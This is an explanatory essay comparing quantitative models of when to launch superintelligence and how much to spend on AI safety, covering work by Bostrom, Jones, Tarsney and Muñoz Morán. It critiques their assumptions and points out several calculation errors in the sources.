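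| 80%, reduced by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |
| 80%, reduced by 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 4.2% |

(In the version that counts only years, the paper repeats 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% reduced by 1% a year. The formula gives 31.4.)

The starting risk and the speed of safety research affect the result most. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, raising the starting risk from 5% to 50% changes the advice from launching now to waiting for most of a decade. Faster research can lengthen or shorten the best delay, because waiting barely reduces the risk when progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary when progress is very fast. When only years of life are counted and the starting risk is 50%, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and wait 3.9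 years if it falls by 50%.

When progress is slow, the way people value time can reverse the advice, even with no new information about AI. For a 50% risk falling by 1% a year, adding a 3% discount rate changes "launch now" to a wait of 29 years. Also assuming that later life will be twice as good changes the advice back to "launch now", and adding diminishing value then changes it to a wait of four years.

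Discounting can either lengthen or shorten the best delay before launch. It reduces the weight of the distant years after a launch, which favors waiting, but it also reduces the weight of a delayed benefit, which favors launching sooner. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years when life is equally good before and after launch. When life afterwards is twice as good, the same rate shortens the delay from 9.2 to 6.7 years.

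However good later life would be, launching immediately is justified only if the risk is low enough. As the quality of later life increases, p*, the highest risk at which immediate launch is best, approaches (m0 + δ)/(m0 + δ + r), which is 34% if the risk falls by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%. Above that limit, a short delay is better even if later life would be infinitely good, because it raises the chance of reaching that life by enough to outweigh the loss from waiting.

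### The death rate during the wait

The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death risk of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, but this conversion fails for people whose risk of death rises with age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or only about 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion.

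If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, using an annual death rate of 0.76% in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from 9.4 years to 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. The right delay lies between 9.4 and 20 years, because the people alive today would age during the wait and their death rate would rise. A better model would use actual death rates by age, which are among the most accurately known numbers in the subject.

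The constant rate causes the opposite problem for very long delays. At a 3% discount rate, a 50% risk falling by 0.1% a year gives a best delay of 142 years. In the model, 3% of the people alive today would still be alive then. In reality none would, so for them that delay amounts to never launching.

### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them, and to slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, the system already exists and the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The calculation includes a 3% discount rate, a doubling in quality and γ = 0.26.

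The best pause is then 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of faster progress ends. If the second period lasted three years instead of one, the 1.3-year pause would probably become 3.3 years, so the precise figures mostly reflect Bostrom's guesses about how long each period would last.

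If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, it would often be best to hurry. In a scenario where the system is ten years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conclusion depends on safety research being much more productive once the system exists, and on developers pausing once they have built it.

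Bostrom warns that a pause could also go wrong. AI work might move to armed forces or to less careful countries. Faster chips might accumulate during the pause and make progress more abrupt when it ended, or governments might make a temporary ban permanent. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes and leaves them out of his delay calculations.

In another version, nobody knows how risky the system is. Bostrom gives equal probability to seven starting risks from 1% to 99%, and assumes researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by another 20%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its remaining risk, so a system with a 20% risk of killing everyone still passes four times out of five.

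Even tests this weak are useful because the launch can depend on their results. In the scenario above, testing delays the launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years on average and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the five-year period is twice as fast, testing instead brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing increases expected value in both cases. A rule for responding to evidence is better than a fixed date, as it was for the Londoners who planned to leave at an early warning sign.

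### Long life without superintelligence

Most of the urgency in Bostrom's argument comes from people dying while they wait. If medicine greatly reduced the death rate without superintelligence, waiting would do much less harm. In his example, a treatment reduces age-related decline by 90%, so fifty years of waiting would carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years does today.

Bostrom also calculates the best pauses if the annual death risk falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system exists. The table shows the scenario in which the system already exists.

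| Starting risk | Current death rate, 3% discount rate | Death risk of 1 in 1,400, 3% discount rate | Death risk of 1 in 1,400, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

With such a low death risk, the main reasons to launch are that life afterwards would be better and that people discount the future. If neither were true, p* would be zero, and waiting would be best as long as safety research reduced the risk at all.

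When Bostrom posted a copy on LessWrong, readers objected that he never says how likely such a breakthrough is. He models the speed of safety research in great detail, but he covers the breakthrough, the possibility that most favours waiting, only in a sensitivity check. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, but that it has been slow so far. He offered no numbers.

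The simplest model shows how much this omission could matter. Let s be the chance that people would reach the same 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence. Their life expectancy without it is then s × 1,400 + (1 − s) × 40 years, and the threshold becomes (1 − s) × 97.1%. A 10% chance lowers the threshold to 87%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 49%. Extending the 1,400 years to 100,000 changes it much less.

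Cryonics has a similar effect. For someone with a 5% chance of revival followed by 1,400 more years, remaining life expectancy without superintelligence is 40 + 70 = 110 years, and the threshold is 92%. Bostrom thinks it quite possible that existing methods already preserve people well enough for revival. But very few people sign up, so cryonics barely changes his calculation for the average person.

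### Future generations

The most basic objection is that people care about more than how long they and others now living will survive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's focus on existing people striking, because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Häggström says he cares about future generations, and that the analysis ignores this preference even though he is an existing person.

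Bostrom considers whether people's concern for others would change the best launch date. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This argument covers only people who are already alive, so it doesn't address Häggström's objection.

When readers made the same objection, Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a better view and that working out its consequences separately is useful. He also argued that governments behave more as if they valued their current citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. One critic accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive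 is happy. Bostrom's evidence about governments shows only that they care less about future people.

Even modest concern for future generations can change the timing considerably. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and only years of life count, without discounting, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years. The risk is then still 32%, and life expectancy is 774 years. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. They could then wait about 22 years, which would reduce their life expectancy to 696 years and the risk of extinction to about 16%.

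This happens because life expectancy changes slowly with the launch date near its maximum, so people can reduce risk a lot while giving up little life expectancy. For the same reason, a small error in the model, or a small change in what people value, can shift the best date by a decade or more.

If only humanity's survival mattered, the relevant risk of waiting would be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, not the yearly death rate. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, a successful launch would remove it, and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, it is then best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to just under 1%, compared with 18.6% for people who care only about their own survival. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found a similar gap. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity,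 and concluded that selfish actors should accept even more.

### Consent

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. If someone asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

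A similar objection on LessWrong was that Bostrom's surgery comparison lets a social planner choose the operation for the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks, and that anyone can study the consequences of launching without settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but surgery endangers only the patient who agrees to it, whereas one group's decision to launch would endanger everyone. At a 3% discount rate and a 30% risk, launching now rather than never would be a good gamble for the average 80-year-old and a bad one for the average 20-year-old, so no single person's answer could settle whether to launch.

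Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simplest model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors in each case live 1,400 years. The reader thought nearly everyone would find the second horrifying. Yet the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because it will probably leave nobody alive.

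Bostrom answered that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. He also noted that the second deal would produce very unequal outcomes. Both replies depend on considerations that the simplest model leaves out, so they are also reasons not to base a decision on that model's threshold alone.

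### What the 97% means

In the same exchange, *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of...*, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% probability of catastrophe, or P(doom), acceptable. The figure is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions. He added the later models because the first leaves out so much, and he writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

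Some of Bostrom's own wording encourages the stronger reading. He titles the table containing the 97% figure "Acceptable AI-risk", and writes in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting". The copy of the paper on his website says it "becomes clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the copy on LessWrong, also marked version 1.0, says only that this "becomes plausible".

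Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone spreads a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the analysis of future generations for later, and he thinks policymakers might take the results literally.

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that superintelligence would increase expected lifespan even with up to a 97% chance of extinction. This is accurate for the simplest model, but the threshold falls to 44% if later years are discounted at 3%. When a LessWrong commenter predicted that people would quote the paper selectively to support faster AI development, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same was true of much of his other writing.

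## Faster growth against extinction risk: Charles Jones's models

Bostrom's thresholds depend mainly on how many years of life superintelligence could add. Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, instead asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the higher living standards that economic growth brings. His *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) gives answers from about 2% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value and on whether AI also lengthens life.

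### Consumption and utility

Jones measures how good a year of life is (its utility) by what a person consumes that year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption, and death has a utility of zero. The curvature parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. If γ is above 1, the term c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) is negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows, so utility is bounded, meaning that it never exceeds ū.

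Jones chooses ū using the value of a statistical life, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times annual consumption of about $40,000. If today's consumption is set to 1, today's utility is 6 for every γ, so ū is 6 for logarithmic utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer but has a probability p of killing everyone first. With logarithmic utility, success raises utility from 6 to 6 + ln 10 = 8.3. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − p) × 8.3 > 6, so p can be as high as 28%. With γ = 2, success raises utility only to 7 − 1/10 = 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk is 13%. The table gives the same calculation for other increases in consumption.

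| Rise in consumption | γ = 0.5 | Logarithmic | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 42% | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55 times | 68% | 40% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The acceptable risks differ by a factor of about two for a doubling of consumption, and by far more for gains that nobody has experienced, where there is the least evidence about which curve is right.

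### How long to run the technology

In Jones's simpler model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a constant annual probability h of causing extinction. With a growth rate g, running it for T years gives an expected utility of

e^(−hT) × u(e^(gT)).

Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio is 6 today. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as h × v is less than g, where h is the annual extinction risk and g is the growth rate with AI. If h is 1% and g is 10%, the planner should stop when v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so consumption must first rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With relative risk aversion of γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption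 has risen by only 57%.

| Curvature | Best running time at 1% a year | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Best running time at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 40 years | 55 times | 33% | None |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% | None |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% | None |

At an annual risk of 2%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5, and v is already above that. Under logarithmic utility, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the advice from continuing for 40 years to not starting. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

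Cutting the annual risk tenfold, to 0.1%, nearly doubles the total risk that the planner with logarithmic utility should accept. The planner should run the AI for 940 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is 61%, because the benefits of growth outweigh the annual risk for so long. With γ = 2, the best running time is 27 years and the total risk falls to 2.6%.

Rich and poor people should also disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ = 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. At an annual risk of 2%, the poorer person should want to run the AI for about five years, while the average person should refuse. The richer person should refuse even at 1%.

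### When AI also lengthens life

Jones's other model replaces the annual risk with a single risk of extinction at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The planner counts both living and future people, and discounts future welfare at a net rate of 1%, which is the discount rate minus the birth rate.

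The table shows the highest extinction risk at which launching is better than never launching.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than 25%. Additional consumption can improve a year only slightly because the year's quality is already close to the maximum, while an additional year adds nearly that whole maximum. Jones's August 2025 slides illustrate this with a fourth flat-screen television, which is worth much less to its owner than more years to enjoy the first three.

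The formula from the section on driving, 1/(δ + m), gives results close to these figures. At a net discount rate of 1%, a death rate of 1% gives 50 discounted years and a death rate of 0.5% gives 66.7. If the extra years were the only benefit, launching would therefore be worthwhile up to an extinction risk of 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%.

With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the threshold rises from 29% to about 50% if life expectancy after a launch is 1,400 years instead of 200. A life expectancy of 100,000 years raises the threshold only to 53%, because discounting leaves distant years with little value.

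A lower discount rate can raise or lower the threshold. Jones tries a net rate of −0.45%, at which new births more than offset the discounting. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the threshold falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, the threshold rises from 30% to 91%.

That 91% depends on a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once people live longer. Jones argues that this assumption isn't important and gives another example with a fixed number of births and no discounting. In that example, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%, which is still very high but well below 91%.

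The comparison also depends on what would happen without AI. With γ = 2 and an unchanged death rate, infinite consumption would justify a 14.3% risk if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level. Ordinary growth of 2% a year halves that to 7.1%, because people would become richer anyway. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include growth without AI and the option of pausing for safety research. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind the table of best pauses had settled on local optimums, which were better than nearby choices but not the best overall. After the code was corrected, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile after all.

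### If extra years lose value too

Jones's planner adds up years of life and doesn't value a year less because it belongs to a longer life. Jones uses γ to reduce the value of extra consumption within a year, whereas Bostrom uses γ to reduce the value of extra years.

If we apply Bostrom's curve to the 50 and 66.7 discounted years in Jones's example, using Bostrom's central γ of 0.26, the longer life is worth 24% more than the shorter one instead of 33% more, and the acceptable risk falls from 25% to 19%. Bostrom also uses γ values of 0.15 and 0.35, which give acceptable risks of 22% and 17%. Bostrom's γ would have to be about 0.8, more than twice his highest value, to lower the acceptable risk to 5%, which is about what 10% growth alone justifies when Jones's γ is 2.

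The value of a life could also have a ceiling. As a check, Bostrom tries the function

u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ,

where x is the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years and κ is 0.004. However long the life, its value can't exceed that of 250 years at full weight. This hardly affects Jones's example, where the acceptable risk is still 23%, because 66.7 years is far below the ceiling. But if someone applied the same function to undiscounted years, a life of 1,400 years would already have more than 99% of the maximum value, and extending it to 100,000 years would add almost nothing.

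### Which curvature fits the evidence

Jones prefers a γ of 2 or more, partly because lower values have consequences he finds unappealing. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, offers evidence for lower values of γ in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*. (His slides are dated 2023 but discuss a 2025 paper.) In Jones's model, a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by about γ + 1/6 percent, so a γ of 2 would imply an increase of nearly 2.2%. The studies Lashkari cites find an increase of 0.5% to 1%, which implies a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

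Lashkari's values give an absurd result in the running-time model. If the annual risk is 1% and γ is below 0.9, the planner should never switch the AI off. Extinction becomes practically certain in the long run, but if people survive, their consumption grows fast enough to keep raising expected utility despite the shrinking chance of survival.

The studies aren't enough to decide whether to accept that conclusion, because they only compare people within today's range of incomes. A curve could fit that data well and still level off at much higher consumption. Even if Lashkari is right about the curvature at today's incomes, the case for taking large risks for growth also requires a 55-fold rise in consumption to be as valuable as the same curve predicts.

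### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks what share of GDP they should spend each year on making it safer. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

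Like Bostrom, Jones counts only people alive today in his main calculation. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending against catastrophes, without relying on the value of future generations.

In Jones's model, extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of T years. If people spend a share s of GDP each year until then, the remaining risk is

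p0 × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here p0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. At the best s, the expected life gained from a little more spending is worth as much as the consumption given up.

With Jones's baseline inputs, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows his inputs, the ranges he uses in a Monte Carlo simulation, and the optimal spending when one input changes.

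| Input | Baseline | Range | Recommended spending after changing this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% | 8.3% at 0.5%; 23.2% at 2% |
| Share that spending could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | 5.9% at 20%; 20.8% at 80% |
| Removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% | 7.2% at 20%; 12.5% at 80% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% at $5 million; 20.2% at $15 million |
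| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% at 5 years; 10.2% at 20 years |

The recommended amount falls if the spending is either more or less effective than assumed, because spending that hardly works isn't worth much money, and a smaller amount is enough when it works very well.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, with every value in each range equally likely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. But it was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so fewer than 2% of the runs had an optimum above zero but below 1%. Among the runs where optimal spending was above zero, it averaged about 12%. The runs where it was zero mostly combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

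This distribution is more informative than the baseline result alone because it shows that the baseline is nearly twice the average and that plausible inputs can make the best amount zero. Jones also reports two other simulations. Counting future generations as equal in number to the people now alive raises the average to 18.4% and lowers the share of zeros to 15.0%. Raising the top of the range for extinction risk from 2% to 10% gives an average of 20.7%, with 12.8% zeros.

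### A tenfold mismatch

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own estimate that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of income but treats ten years of income as a single unit when it calculates the cost of spending, which makes the spending look like a tenth of its actual cost. When both are measured in years of income, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of risk reduction, so the best amount to spend is zero.

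The baseline recommendation of 15.8% would be correct for an extinction risk of 10%, not 1%, and the 8.3% that Jones gives for a risk of 0.5% would be correct for 5%. A rough calculation suggests that more than four in five runs of the main simulation would recommend spending nothing, instead of one in three. More runs could not have revealed the problem, because every run uses the same formula. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the original results.

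There may still be a good case for spending a great deal on safety. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those risks, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP. Jones also says in his slides that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year. In the corrected model, with the other inputs at their baseline values, justifying that amount requires an extinction risk of about 2.4%. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones says that even a 1% risk justifies economically large action. People might well pay a lot to eliminate such a risk, but how much they should spend depends on how much of it the money would remove.

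Longer lives can also make spending worthwhile. In the corrected baseline, the best amount to spend is zero for people with 40 years left. At Jones's 1% discount rate, an endless life is worth about three times as much as 40 years, which raises the recommended spending to 2.7% of GDP. Without discounting, a life of 1,000 years is worth 25 times as much as 40 years, which raises it to about 25%.

### What the spending would buy

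Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety spending reduces extinction risk. In a quick estimate, Jones assumes that spending 1% more on safety would reduce the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. His baseline implies a reduction of 0.275%, about 27 times as large. Lashkari questions whether we know what the money would pay for, since many proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. For comparison, he puts US spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP and investment in AI at about 1%.

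Jones also asks whether a planner should be averse to ambiguity, which means choosing the action that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. In his running-time model, such a planner who thinks the annual risk could be either 1% or 2% would act as if it were 2% and never start the AI, even with logarithmic utility.

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. She suggests extending the model so that each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens. A government that counts only its citizens' lives will undervalue safety work that protects everyone, and may prefer to let other countries pay for it.

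## Reducing extinction risk when the length of humanity's future is unknown

Jones's main calculation counts only people alive today. If future generations count too, the relevant lifespan is humanity's, and nobody knows whether that is a few centuries or hundreds of millions of years. If it is long enough, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk seems to be worth more than almost anything else people could do. This is the main argument for longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mostly on effects in the very distant future.

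Tarsney (2020) illustrates the argument with figures in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The Earth could stay habitable for about another 500 million years, and people now enjoy roughly 6 billion QALYs a year. If that continued until the Earth became uninhabitable, the total would be 3 × 10¹⁸ QALYs, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 3 billion QALYs. Tarsney estimates that giving $1 million in cash to very poor people is worth 3,000 QALYs, so the reduction in risk would be worth as much as $1 trillion of cash transfers.

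If people settled other stars, the total would be far larger. In one of Tarsney's scenarios, the average star supports 300 million people on Earth-like planets. In another, which uses an estimate by Bostrom, computers powered by an average star run 10²⁵ simulated minds. The Milky Way's 200 billion stars would support 6 × 10¹⁹ people at once in the first scenario and 2 × 10³⁶ simulated minds in the second, a difference of more than 16 orders of magnitude.

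### One over the yearly risk

These totals assume that humanity survives long enough to reach them. If the risk of extinction stays at r every year, humanity can expect about 1/r more years, by the same rule as for a person who doesn't age. A risk of one in six per century is about 0.18% a year, which gives about 550 years. A risk of one in a million per year gives a million years.

The value of spending on the problem also depends on how much it reduces the risk. Tarsney deliberately starts from a low estimate. He supposes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, humanity could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A grant of $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would reduce the risk by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. For comparison, he cites a study of biotechnology whose highest risk estimate implies a reduction of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and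 an estimate by Benjamin Todd that implies 10⁻⁷.

The table multiplies each of these by the expected number of years and by 6 billion QALYs a year.

| Humanity's expected future | Risk reduced by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Risk reduced by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Risk reduced by 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 years | 0.07 QALYs | 2,600 | 330,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1.2 | 48,000 | 6 million |
| 1 million years | 120 | 4.8 million | 600 million |
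| 500 million years | 60,000 | 2.4 billion | 300 billion |

The results cover nearly 13 orders of magnitude. Cash transfers, which yield 3,000 QALYs, are the better use of the money in four of the twelve cases.

The most optimistic of the three reductions justifies the spending even without counting the distant future. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry make this point in a 2022 critique of Tarsney's paper by counting only people alive today. They assume 7 billion people with about 40 years left each and put the total at 28 billion QALYs, but the correct product is 280 billion. A reduction of 10⁻⁷ is then worth 28,000 QALYs to people now living, about nine times as much as the cash transfers. A reduction of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ is worth only 224, so anyone who accepts that figure has to count future generations to justify the spending.

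### Why a higher risk doesn't make the work more valuable

It seems natural that the more dangerous the world is, the more valuable it must be to make it safer. But in the simplest model, the value doesn't depend on the level of danger at all. Suppose the risk of extinction is r every year, and a project removes a fraction f of this year's risk. The project raises humanity's chance of surviving the year by f × r, and survival is worth 1/r years. The gain is

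f × r × 1/r = f years.

Halving this year's risk is therefore worth half a year of the world as it is now, whether the risk is 1% or one in a million. Removing all risk for a century is worth a century of it. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards from something else, and these two effects cancel.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán explains that the philosopher David Thorstad used models of this kind to argue that pessimism about extinction doesn't support the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value, and can even undermine it.

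The result is different for a project that lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A one-point reduction is worth 0.01/r years, which is 5.5 years at a risk of one in six per century and 10,000 years at one in a million per year. Here too, the work is most valuable if the future is otherwise safe.

Thorstad has also objected to treating a tiny change in humanity's chance of reaching the distant future as a modest achievement. The problem shows up in the opening calculation, which multiplied a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk by 500 million years of survival. At a risk of one in a million per year, the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 10²¹⁷. For that chance to be even one in a billion, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 24 million for the whole 500 million years. A small project can't keep the risk that low for that long, so the argument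 depends on something else doing so.

### The time of perils

Many people who put a high value on preventing extinction assume that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI make the risk of extinction unusually high. They also assume that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

In one example, Muñoz Morán assumes that the risk of extinction is 20% over the next century, or about 0.22% a year, and 0.01% a year after that. The example also has the universe lasting 10,000 years, with every year as good as the present one. Humanity can then expect to survive for 5,117 years, and halving the risk for the next five years adds 28.6 years. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year forever, the same reduction would add only 2.5 years.

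Without the 10,000-year limit, the result depends almost entirely on the later risk.

| Annual risk after the first century | Years gained by halving the risk for five years |
|---|---|
| 0.22% (no change) | 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 45 |
| 1 in a million | 4,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450,000 |

Tarsney gives two reasons to expect the risk to fall. A civilisation spread across many stars would be safe from nearly all natural disasters, and surviving the next thousand years would suggest that the dangers were not so severe. But dispersal gives less protection against a hostile superintelligence or a war. Tarsney also notes that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined the risks that most worry people today, so our inability to think of what might destroy an interstellar civilisation is only weak evidence that nothing would.

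The time of perils hypothesis can matter even to people who aren't confident in it. If there is a 10% chance that the later risk will be one in a million, and otherwise it stays at 0.22%, the project in the table adds about 450 years on average. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 10% chance of the lower risk.

### Rethink Priorities' twenty scenarios

Muñoz Morán wrote his report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good. He tested how far the value of reducing extinction risk depends on assumptions about the future, using the formula

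expected value = Σ (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₜ) × vₜ,

where rₜ is the risk of extinction in year t and vₜ is the value of that year if humanity survives it. He combined four patterns of risk with five patterns of value. The risk could be constant, follow a time of perils, include two dangerous periods (which he calls great filters), or decay gradually to a low level. The value of a year could stay the same, grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube, or grow quickly and then level off. Cubic growth represents a civilisation expanding through space in every direction.

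The next table shows the value of removing 0.01% of the risk for five years. One unit is a year of the present world, or about 6.8 billion QALYs.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Growth to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
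| Gradual decay | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The same project is worth about four hours of the present world in one scenario and 54,600 years in another, a difference of eight orders of magnitude. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth.

The two assumptions also reinforce each other, because a safer civilisation has longer to grow. Changing from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the result by about 700 if the risk is constant, but by 6 million in a time of perils. With a constant risk r and no ceiling, the expected value of the future is approximately 1/r if value is constant, 1/r² if it grows linearly, 2/r³ if it grows quadratically, and 6/r⁴ if it grows cubically. Lowering the risk by a factor of ten therefore multiplies the expected value by ten if value is constant and by 10,000 if it grows cubically.

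The results are therefore extremely sensitive to the model's default for the later risk, 0.01% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is about 1 in 10⁴³, which practically rules out the long future that most longtermists have in mind. Using one in a million per year instead would raise the cubic result by a factor of about 100 million. Little evidence supports either number, so Muñoz Morán warns against putting much weight on specific results.

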